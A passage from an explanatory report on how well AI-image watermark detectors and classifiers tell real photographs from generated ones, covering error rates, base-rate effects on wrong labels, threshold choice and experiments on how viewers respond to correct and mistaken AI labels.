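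Google can change such verdicts without altering any picture already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues explain that engineers can update the detector at any time, whereas the part of the system that adds watermarks is hard to revise because old watermarks have to stay readable. Engineers can also replace the calibration pictures. If the original set contained too few pictures like the ones politicians post, adding more would raise p for all five and could move them from "made or edited" to "Unsure".

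Whether five errors is a lot depends on how many real pictures people had checked. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector should falsely flag about five in 5,000 authentic pictures. Five flags in a few dozen would mean something was badly wrong with the detector, or the pictures really did have watermarks.

The original camera files would be better evidence than anyone's denial. If the detector found no watermark in the camera file but scored the posted version high, a change made between the two must have raised the score. The editing history might then show whether an AI tool or an ordinary filter made that change. If the camera file also scored high, and the camera had no generative features, a chance resemblance to a watermark would be a much more likely explanation.

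### The McConnell picture

The argument for keeping such detectors despite these errors is that they can expose fakes like the picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The picture could seem plausible because his absence from public life after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 had led many people to speculate about his health. The Next Web reports that people reposted screenshots of it across Reddit and X, but Snopes could still find the SynthID watermark.

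The Next Web calls this SynthID's first high-profile success, but in January The Intercept had mentioned an earlier one, involving a fake picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, under arrest. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) also used the watermark, to show that a picture of the British home secretary came from OpenAI's tools. That was in September, a month before the charity reported the errors in Google's detector.

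A positive result from a working detector is strong evidence that a picture is marked. At the settings in Google's benchmark, a flag is about 1,000 times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one. Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than watermark detectors. Repeating the check on several screenshots of the same picture adds less evidence than it seems to, because if an unmarked picture scores high by chance, close copies of it probably will too.

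A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, and it depends on which tool the user picked. For eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, published in July, a reporter tried a few images on Google's and OpenAI's checkers. Gemini detected a cropped image from Google's model but not one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool detected an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, as well as images from Gemini. Google's new site has since closed part of this gap by checking for both companies' watermarks, but that doesn't address the missed screenshot. If the screenshot still had a faint watermark, a lower detection threshold might have caught it, but would also have falsely flagged more real photographs.

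## How often do classifiers flag authentic media, and how many labels are wrong as a result?

A classifier judges a picture by its pixels alone, and ordinary processing can make a real photograph resemble a generated one.

### What a classifier learns

Developers train a classifier on a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones, adjusting it until it scores the generated pictures high and the real ones low. They don't specify which differences it should use, so it can use any that separate the two sets.

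One such difference arises because most current image generators compose a picture in compressed form, then use a network called a decoder to expand it into pixels. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) explains that a picture produced by a decoder hardly changes when it is compressed and decoded again, while a camera photograph changes more because it was never limited to what the decoder can produce. A detector called AEROBLADE compresses and decodes a picture and treats a small change as a sign of AI.

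A slightly blurred photograph also changes very little, since it has little fine detail to lose. Pandey set AEROBLADE's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary real photographs. At that threshold, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of mildly blurred real photographs on one benchmark and 23% to 25% on two others.

Training a detector on blurred photographs marked as real can prevent many false flags on degraded photographs. Pandey built a detector this way, and it wrongly flagged 4% of degraded photographs, compared with 40% without those training examples. However, its detection rate for generated images was also 8.6 percentage points lower.

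Noise reduction can cause the same trouble as blur, since it smooths away the fine grain of a camera sensor. Upscaling can instead add detail that the sensor never recorded. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) studies cameras with built-in AI for enlarging pictures and for low light, and warns that invented detail in text can easily change how people interpret a picture. A classifier that reacts to such detail has detected real neural network output, even though the photographer did nothing more than take the picture.

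Many detectors rely on fine detail that compression removes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a combination of five detectors, three of which rely on such detail. The combination misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, with 66 false positives and 40 false negatives. The misclassified images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the others. Heavy JPEG compression also adds visible edges around blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. *FAIR* (2026), which proposes a training method for detectors, suggests that these false edges explain why one detector performed worse at low JPEG quality.

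File format can also affect how often a detector flags real images. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) found that saving pictures as WebP, a format common on websites, raised the AI scores of real images by 0.9 standard deviations in one version of the detector and 1.1 in another, but hardly changed the scores of generated images. If the scores of real photographs follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, a rise of one standard deviation would increase that to about 9%.

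Some detectors may score well because of accidents in how researchers collected the images. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark, the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon, another benchmark, is 500 pixels wide, compared with one of the 11,170 generated images. A program that checked only the width would therefore sort Chameleon's images almost perfectly, but it would be useless for images on Instagram.

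Platforms resize and compress pictures differently, so the same photograph can get different scores depending on where someone downloaded it. *TrueFake* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors, includes 60,000 images uploaded to three social networks. Each network resized images under different conditions, and X left those of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched.

### Fifteen photographs from a war

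In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard ran 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran through five commercial tools. The images came from news organisations such as Reuters and The Associated Press and from Google Earth. NewsGuard also asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to improve the lighting of each picture and blur unnecessary parts of the background. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of AI:

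| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly AI-edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

Together the tools flagged authentic images in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13.3%.

Three of the companies offered explanations. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, said that low image quality can affect the result. These explanations fit the laboratory findings but don't establish what went wrong with any particular picture. Running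 the news agency's original file through the same tool would show whether later processing had caused the error.

Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools with much confidence. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of authentic images has about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05), so the perfect scores of Hive and Sightengine suggest only that their true false-positive rates are below roughly 18%. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with a true rate from 16% to 68%. The 13.3% average is also less reliable than an average of 75 independent verdicts would be, because all five tools judged the same 15 images.

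*SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same tools on a larger set of 450 real images of documents, notices, receipts and screenshots. Hive wrongly flagged 0.9% of them, Sightengine 5.6% and AI or Not 6.7%. Hive's clean result in NewsGuard's audit was therefore probably not just luck. Sightengine may have been luckier, because a tool with a 5.6% error rate would make no mistakes on 15 images about 42% of the time. These rates may not apply to war photographs, though. Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the images, and a majority vote wrongly flagged 27% of the real ones, more than any of the three tools did.

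The results for lightly edited images depend on what the tools are supposed to detect. An image generator asked to improve a photo's lighting usually regenerates the whole picture, so a flag is defensible, though an "AI-generated" label would overstate the change. Ng told NewsGuard that his company's tool classifies a real image with any AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is meant to flag only fully generated or heavily edited images. The two tools would therefore disagree about a portrait lightly retouched with AI, even if both worked perfectly.

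The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more favourable results for detectors on authentic media. In its tests, detectors did better on real images than on fakes and performed well on real videos, including iPhone recordings. All the detectors tested on audio correctly classified a recording of a reporter reading an AI-written text as real. Most detectors missed AI alterations to real images.

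### Larger tests on real photographs

The most relevant large test uses pictures from the news. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, gathered 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 models:

| Type of model | Average false positive rate | Average share of AI images found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 11.6% | 27.6% |
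| 6 language models specialised in image forensics | 17.8% | 38.7% |
| 8 general-purpose models that accept images | 5.6% | 51.9% |

False positive rates varied widely between models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose model, flagged 1.4% of the genuine photographs, while the forensic model FakeVLM flagged 49.5%. On average, the specialised tools did worse than the general-purpose models at both tasks.

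General-purpose models can use facts about the world to judge whether an image is authentic. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. This is a sensible way to detect a fabricated event, but it could also lead a model to flag a genuine photograph of something surprising, particularly if the event happened after the model was trained.

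In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through platforms such as WhatsApp, Facebook and X, two to six times each. Afterwards, 14 of 17 detectors missed more of the AI images than before. Compression apparently made AI images look more real to these detectors, the opposite of what NewsGuard's companies described.

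Some detectors also wrongly flagged more real images after the images had been shared. The false positive rate of a detector called DNF rose from 0.95% to 5.55%, nearly six times as high. For another detector, DRCT-ConvB, it rose only from 4.5% to 4.9%. A platform would therefore have to measure the effect for its own detector, using pictures that have been through its own upload process.

Phone cameras may cause errors before anyone shares a picture. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, point out that detector developers take many of their "real" examples from old collections such as ImageNet (2009). A modern phone typically combines several exposures into one photograph, often using neural networks related to those in image generators. Keuper and Keuper tested older detectors on a few dozen pictures from two iPhones. One detector accepted as real all the iPhone 13 mini pictures taken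 in good light, half of those taken in poor light, and none from the iPhone 15 Pro. Another accepted every iPhone 15 Pro picture, so phone processing does not fool every detector.

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, followed this up with 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web and twelve detectors. If neural processing were the main cause of false positives, phones that use more of it should produce more of them. Only two detectors followed this pattern, while four showed the opposite and six showed no clear difference. This does not settle the matter for current phones, because in the collection that supplied the photographs, only 0.03% of images with a known phone release date came from models released in 2021 or later.

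In the same study, the false positive rate depended heavily on which pictures were used to set the threshold. The detector UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs when von Stryk and Keuper set its threshold using pictures from an older type of generator, and 39.1% when they used a modern benchmark. With thresholds set on the modern benchmark, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs.

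These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags authentic images at the same rate as it misses AI images on the benchmark. Even the best of the twelve detectors was only slightly better than guessing on modern AI images, and at that threshold, such a detector misclassifies roughly 40% to 50% of each group. A platform would choose a much stricter threshold, but these detectors would then miss most AI images. With the false positive rate held at 5% on the benchmark, none of them found more than 13.5% of the AI images.

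### From error rates to wrong labels

Suppose people upload a million items to a platform and 5% of them, or 50,000, are AI-made. A detector that catches 90% of these produces 45,000 correct labels. If it also flags 1% of the 950,000 authentic items, it produces 9,500 wrong ones. The share of labels that are wrong is:

9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 45,000) = 17%

The detector wrongly labels 1% of authentic items as AI-made. Because authentic items outnumber AI-made ones by 19 to 1, these errors account for about one in six of its AI labels.

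| AI-made share of uploads | AI-made items caught | False positive rate | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 5% | 90% | 13.3% (NewsGuard's average) | 45,000 | 126,350 | 74% |
| 5% | 75.2% | 0.9% (Hive, documents and screenshots) | 37,600 | 8,550 | 19% |
| 5% | 60% | 1.57% (Gemini-3.8-Flash, news pictures) | 30,000 | 14,915 | 33% |

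The last two rows combine detection and error rates from the same tests, by Yang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, with an assumed 5% base rate. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the best overall accuracy of the 24 models on news pictures, but a third of its labels would be wrong at that base rate.

If 5% of uploads are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of them can flag only about 0.5% of authentic items before more than 10% of its labels are wrong. If 1% are AI-made, the limit is about 0.1%. A test with 15 or 638 images is too small to show that a tool meets a limit that low. If a tool flagged none of 3,000 authentic images, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 0.1%.

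The base rate that matters is the share of AI-made items among those the tool checks. A fact-checker mostly looks at suspicious pictures, so perhaps half of them are AI-made. At the 1% false positive rate and 90% detection rate in the first row, only about 1% of the fact-checker's positive results would be wrong. The same detector could therefore be very useful in a newsroom but produce far too many wrong labels when a platform runs it on every upload.

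When the base rate of AI-generated content is high, as in music streaming, a smaller share of flags is wrong. In June 2026, Deezer (2026) was receiving nearly 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than 44% of all deliveries, and estimated that its detector missed 0.2% of them. Deezer's *Detect AI music* reports a false positive rate below 0.01%. At that rate, the detector should wrongly flag fewer than ten of the roughly 95,000 other tracks delivered each day, or at most about one in 8,000 of all the tracks it flags. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, only about 1.3% of the flags would be wrong.

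Deezer sells the detector behind these figures, and its count of AI tracks also depends on that detector. Still, music may be easier to classify than photographs. Deezer looks only for tracks that are 100% AI-generated, which excludes songs with a little AI assistance, and a few services such as Suno and Udio produce much of the AI music. Deezer also receives tracks delivered for streaming, whereas a photograph on a social network may be a screenshot of a repost. Even with fewer than ten errors a day, Deezer could wrongly flag as many as 3,500 tracks a year and exclude them from its recommendations.

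### What platforms leave unlabelled

Pandey measured how many more AI images a stricter threshold misses, using SimLBR, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. SimLBR found 85% of the AI images in GenImage with a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, and 74% with one set for 1%. NewsGuard saw a similar pattern across companies when it used AI to change what its 15 images showed, for instance by adding a missile strike. AI or Not caught all 15 altered images, while Sightengine, which had flagged no authentic images, caught five.

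In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled only 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. All the platforms except Instagram had improved. YouTube's figure may be out of date because it predates the automatic detection that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May.

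AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates platforms, looked at AI content that other people had posted. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram 23% did, but this was based on only 13 posts.

Some of these labels are missing for reasons other than protecting real photographs. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file's Content Credentials named the tool, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-made, and none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. The platforms could have used the credentials to label the video without a classifier.

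Indicator's results suggest similar failures. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used to upload it. According to IPTC, Meta's image generator records the digital source type in the file's standard photo metadata, yet other platforms missed some of the pictures that Instagram labelled.

If platforms read such metadata properly, less AI content would go unlabeled, and classifiers would not have to flag more ordinary photographs. But more labels could overstate AI's role in a picture, as happened on Instagram in 2024, unless platforms also distinguish created pictures from edited ones. For AI content without metadata or a detectable watermark, a platform still has to decide how high a classifier's score must be before it applies a label.

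### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item is AI-made, *W* the cost of a wrong label and *M* the cost of a missing label. If the platform labels the item, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the label is wrong, so the expected cost is:

(1 − *p*) × *W*

If the platform leaves it unlabelled, the expected cost is:

*p* × *M*

Labelling is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*. Rearranging this gives the rule:

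label if *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

A platform that considers a wrong label four times as bad as a missing one would label media only if the probability that it is AI-generated is above 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the cut-off NewsGuard used. If a missing label is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

The same weighting can help a platform decide whether a labelling system is worth having. In the first example, with 5% AI-made uploads, the detector correctly labels 45,000 AI-made items and wrongly labels 9,500 authentic ones. If a wrong label is four times as harmful as a missing one, those 9,500 do as much harm as 38,000 missing labels, so the system does slightly more good than harm. With 1% AI-made uploads, the detector correctly labels only 9,000 items, while its 9,900 wrong labels do as much harm as 39,600 missing ones. The platform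 would then do better to switch the detector off or raise its threshold.

The rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of the items given a probability of 80% are AI-made. Detector scores often aren't calibrated. *FAIR* found that a standard detector made many of its mistakes with scores above 0.9. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) raised the average accuracy of one existing detector, Effort, from 79% to 89% by recalibrating it.

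Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a test set in which half the pictures are AI-made. Among test pictures that score 80%, AI-made ones outnumber authentic ones by four to one. On a platform where authentic uploads outnumber AI-made ones by 19 to 1, the odds that an upload with this score is AI-made are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

The score would have to be about 98.7% for the real probability to reach 80% on that platform. A score of 50%, the usual cut-off, would correspond to a real probability of 5%, the same as for an unchecked upload.

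Blachez and colleagues report that Hive gave the café video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. If Hive had calibrated this score on an even mix of authentic and AI-made videos, and if 5% of comparable videos were AI-made, the probability would have been about 62%, too low for a label under the 80% rule. These assumptions may not hold for Hive or for a video whose authenticity people already disputed, but the calculation shows why even a very high score may not justify a label.

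The cost ratio is harder to obtain than a calibrated probability because a developer can't measure it on a test set. A news photographer and an election official worried about fakes could reasonably choose different ratios, and the same person might choose different ratios for holiday snapshots and pictures of a bombing. A quick appeal would lower the cost of a wrong label and so justify a lower threshold. The cost of a missing label should include only the harm that the label would have prevented, which is small if hardly anyone notices the label, however dangerous the fake.

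## What do viewers believe when a real picture is labelled as AI?

The harm a wrong label does depends largely on what viewers conclude from it. Someone who sees an AI label on a genuine photograph of a flood may decide that AI made the picture, that the flood never happened, or both. A viewer who believes only the first may take the picture for an AI illustration of a real flood. Experiments often measure only one of these beliefs, and few have put an AI label on a real picture.

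### A survey with deliberate errors

Höltervennhoff and colleagues did so in April 2025, in their survey of 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 mock social media posts, six of each of these kinds:

| Picture | Claim in the caption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | True | An officer saved ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington |
| Human-made | False | A new animal species is taking over at Chernobyl |
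| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* |
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England |

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group saw no labels. In the labelling group, all twelve AI-generated pictures had an "AI-Generated" label and none of the human-made ones did. The mislabelling group saw two errors in every set of six, so four human-made pictures had the label and four AI-generated ones lacked it. A third of the labels this group saw were therefore wrong. The researchers rotated the errors so that each post was mislabelled for some participants but not for others.

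For each post, participants answered whether they believed the claim. The simplest measure of how well they did is accuracy, the share of claims they judged correctly. But someone who rejects every claim also gets half of them right, without telling a single true one from a false one. The researchers therefore calculated sensitivity as well:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

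The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A participant who believes 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones has a sensitivity of about 2. Sensitivity is 0 for a participant who believes true and false claims equally often, however trusting or suspicious they are.

Labels made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups with labels. Both figures are low, and participants in all groups tended to disbelieve the claims. At their average level of suspicion, a sensitivity of 0.47 corresponds to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, while 0.41 corresponds to about 40% and 25%. The difference in sensitivity was only just statistically significant (p = .046, meaning chance alone would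 produce a gap this large about 5% of the time).

The small overall change conceals shifts in opposite directions:

| Picture and claim | Belief with labels, compared with no labels | Belief with labelling errors, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, false | Lower | Higher |
| AI-generated, true | Lower | Higher |
| Human-made, false | Higher | No significant change (p = .26) |
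| Human-made, true | No significant change (p = .74) | No significant change (p = .18) |

Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating a labelled post as probably false and an unlabelled one as probably true. The researchers had considered that labels might instead make people think harder about every post, or at least about the labelled ones, but then participants should have judged more claims correctly. The shortcut had a modest effect. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

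The study's design made the shortcut of distrusting labelled posts look worse than it might be on a real platform. Half of the claims with AI-generated pictures were true, so the label gave no clue to whether a claim was true. The researchers had not found enough true claims with AI-generated pictures on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. If realistic AI pictures in the news mostly accompany false claims, viewers who distrust labelled posts will often be right.

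Viewers who disbelieve a caption because the photograph is labelled as AI will be wrong whenever the photograph is authentic and the caption is true. A false positive could even help when a real photograph, such as the Chernobyl one, has a false caption, because viewers would reject the false claim, though on the mistaken belief that the photograph was AI-generated.

### What happened to the mislabelled photographs

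The last column of the table is the most relevant to false positives. When two of the six human-made pictures with true claims were labelled as AI, average belief in the six claims fell, as expected from the shortcut, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that there were too few trials. Averaging over all six pictures also makes the effect look smaller. If a wrong label reduced belief by 6 percentage points, the average would fall by only 2.

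That explanation is incomplete, because the AI-generated pictures had the same number of labelling errors. Removing the label from two in six AI-generated pictures clearly affected belief, with test statistics three to four times as large as those for the human-made pictures. Wrongly labelling a real photograph may therefore affect belief less than leaving the label off an AI-generated picture.

Participants may have believed a real photograph despite its AI label for several reasons. Some of the photographs had been in the news, including one of cars piled up in Valencia after the floods of October 2024, and participants who remembered the event did not need the label. A real photograph may also contain enough convincing detail to outweigh a two-word label. Participants may also have discounted the label because the instructions described it only as marking images that "might be generated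 using AI". The survey cannot separate these explanations. A better test would compare belief in the same photograph with and without the label, using many more mislabelled photographs and events that participants had never heard of.

A second study suggests that people do accept a wrong label about a picture's origin. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) tested AI labels on political images in an online experiment. The labels made participants think that humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it. But the labels had no effect on whether participants considered the content true or intended to engage with it.

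If that result holds generally, a false positive misleads viewers about how a photograph was made but does not change what they believe about the event. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests otherwise, because labels did change which claims people believed, although the clear changes did not involve mislabelled photographs. On present evidence, viewers are probably more likely to believe a wrong label than to change their view of the event because of it.

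### False accusations against a real video

For video, the closest experiment used an accusation much stronger than an AI label. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants a genuine clip of the European politician Frans Timmermans talking about the EU's Green Deal climate policies. Some then read an invented fact-check saying that the clip was a deepfake and that AI had made Timmermans say things he never said. Others read one saying only that the clip contained inaccurate claims.

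Both versions made the real video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, those who saw no fact-check rated the clip's credibility at 4.37 out of 7 on average, and those who read the deepfake accusation rated it at 3.78. In the main experiment, the video was still less credible three days later. A fact-check that arrived three days after the video also lowered its credibility, which is relevant to platforms because they may label a post after many people have seen it. Support for the Green Deal didn't change.

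Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it damaged the video's credibility just as much. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may prompt people to reconsider something they would otherwise have accepted. The effect was stronger among participants who considered climate change urgent, so sympathy with the speaker's message did not prevent it.

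It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a label reading "AI info". The invented fact-check also accused a "climate lobby" of manipulating the video, and no platform label makes accusations of that sort. The milder version did not mention AI, so the drop in credibility may have had little to do with AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two groups that had seen the same material in the first session rated the video differently, by a statistically significant margin, and the group that read the deepfake accusation was significantly below only two of the three groups that had read nothing.

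People can also come to doubt real video even when the labels are correct. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 participants videos of President Biden with labels correctly identifying each statement as real or deepfaked. Participants later remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake, but only 84.2% of the real videos as real.

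General warnings that viewers may encounter deepfakes, without identifying any, seem to harm people's judgement more than they help it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies, by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2021) and by Lewis and colleagues (2023), in which such warnings made participants more sceptical of the videos they saw. Participants could not reliably tell which videos were fake, so they doubted the real ones too. A label on a specific item at least directs doubt at that item, but a false positive directs it at a real one.

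This doubt adds to existing scepticism. Pfänder and Altay (2025), a review of 67 papers cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. A warning on a true story would therefore harm such an audience more than a missing warning on a false one, though the balance also depends on how much harm each false story does.

### What correct labels suggest about wrong ones

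Far more experiments have tested correct labels on AI-made pictures than wrong labels on real ones. Their results are useful here because viewers who see an AI label on a picture that looks like a photograph have nearly the same information whether the label is right or wrong. The comparison fails when viewers recognise the photograph or have seen other pictures of the event, as some participants in the mislabelling group probably had.

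In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts. Six had real news photographs and six had generated or altered pictures, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-generated" on three of the six fakes, and a third saw "Misleading" on three of them. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

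The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.09 on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely), or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings varied). The "Misleading" label lowered it by almost the same amount, 0.28 standard deviations. Participants therefore treated a description of how a picture was made much like a warning that it was deceptive. That inference was right for these fakes, but it would be wrong for a real photograph mislabelled as AI-generated, and it would misread the label on an AI illustration of a real event.

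Pawelczyk and colleagues put no labels on the real news photographs, so they did not test false positives, but one labelled picture comes close to being one. It showed Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, with a sign whose wording somebody had changed from "Free Palestine" to an insult against Israel. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this could be ordinary photo editing, in which case the label "AI-generated" would have been wrong. The picture still misrepresented the event, so a participant who believed it less because of the label had a more accurate view of what happened.

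The size of the effect varies across studies. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with a December 2023 American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which the same "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14 standard deviations. The difference could come from the country, the pictures or the public's additional experience with AI in the sixteen months between the experiments. The German participants were young, averaging about 31 years old, and rated their own internet skills highly, so older users may react differently.

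*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images made participants less likely to believe or share the posts, even when the claims were true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that labels reduced belief in true claims. A newspaper's true report could lose credibility in a similar way if its photograph were wrongly labelled as AI-generated and readers had no other reason to trust the photograph.

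### The evidence from text

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested wrong labels, but on headlines rather than pictures. In two experiments, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label. Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "False", but they were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

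This assumption would make labels that overstate the extent of AI use particularly damaging. A viewer who reads "AI" as "entirely AI" will discount a whole photograph because of one retouched speck. Nobody has shown that people make the same assumption about photographs, but it seems likely, since a short label doesn't indicate how much AI was used.

More detailed labels may correct the assumption that a labelled picture is entirely AI-generated without restoring viewers' belief in what it shows. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a trial system in which creators could mark the generated regions of a picture and explain what they had used AI for. Fifteen viewers examined posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They became more aware that a picture could be partly edited with AI, and they used the explanations to judge posts. But viewers who approved of a creator's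 disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. With so few participants, the study can suggest how people reason but not how common each reaction is.

Applying results from text to photographs is also risky because the labels concern different things. A label on a headline concerns who wrote a claim, while a label on a news photograph concerns the evidence for a claim that somebody else usually makes in the caption. If readers trust the reporter, they might disregard doubts about the photograph, and the harm would be smaller than the headline experiments suggest. But if the photograph is the only evidence, as with a bystander's picture of an attack, doubts about it could do much more harm than doubts about a headline.

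Several studies of text have found small effects or none. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article about universal basic income. Half saw a line at the end that attributed the article to ChatGPT. This line lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. Participants who saw it were also less interested in the policy, but no less supportive of it and no more worried about misinformation in general. The sample is better than most because it was drawn from randomly selected British addresses, not from people who had signed up to take online surveys.

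Participants who had read about generative AI just before the article reacted less to the label, though Wang and colleagues had expected them to react more. If familiarity with AI weakens the reaction, labels may do less damage to real photographs as AI becomes more ordinary, but they may also do less to discredit fakes.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on messages about public policies. The messages shifted participants' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people, how accurate they seemed or whether participants would share them. This may be because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A photograph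 contains no argument, so the result may not apply if a label makes viewers stop believing that a camera took the picture.

The Debrief reports on an experiment, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which an AI label on social media science posts made misinformation more credible to readers and correct information less so. Most other studies have not found that labels make false claims more believable, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one. The loss of belief in correct information is a more common finding.

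Labels can have weak effects on images as well as text. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested AI labels, fact-check labels and notes written by other users on false AI-generated images, with 1,018 Dutch participants. They found no significant overall difference in effectiveness and concluded that labelling had a limited impact, though users' notes worked best on posts about immigration. A label that does little to discredit a fake probably also does little to discredit a real photograph when applied by mistake, so weak labels reduce the harm from labelling errors as well as the benefit of labelling.

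### Pictures without a label

A wrong label may also make a real photograph seem less credible than the unlabelled items around it. Once some items have AI labels, viewers may assume that unlabelled items are real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised this possibility under the name "implied un-manipulated effect". The idea comes from research on fact-checking, where Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings.

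In a study of pictures by Pawelczyk and colleagues, participants who had seen labels on some posts rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments, that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

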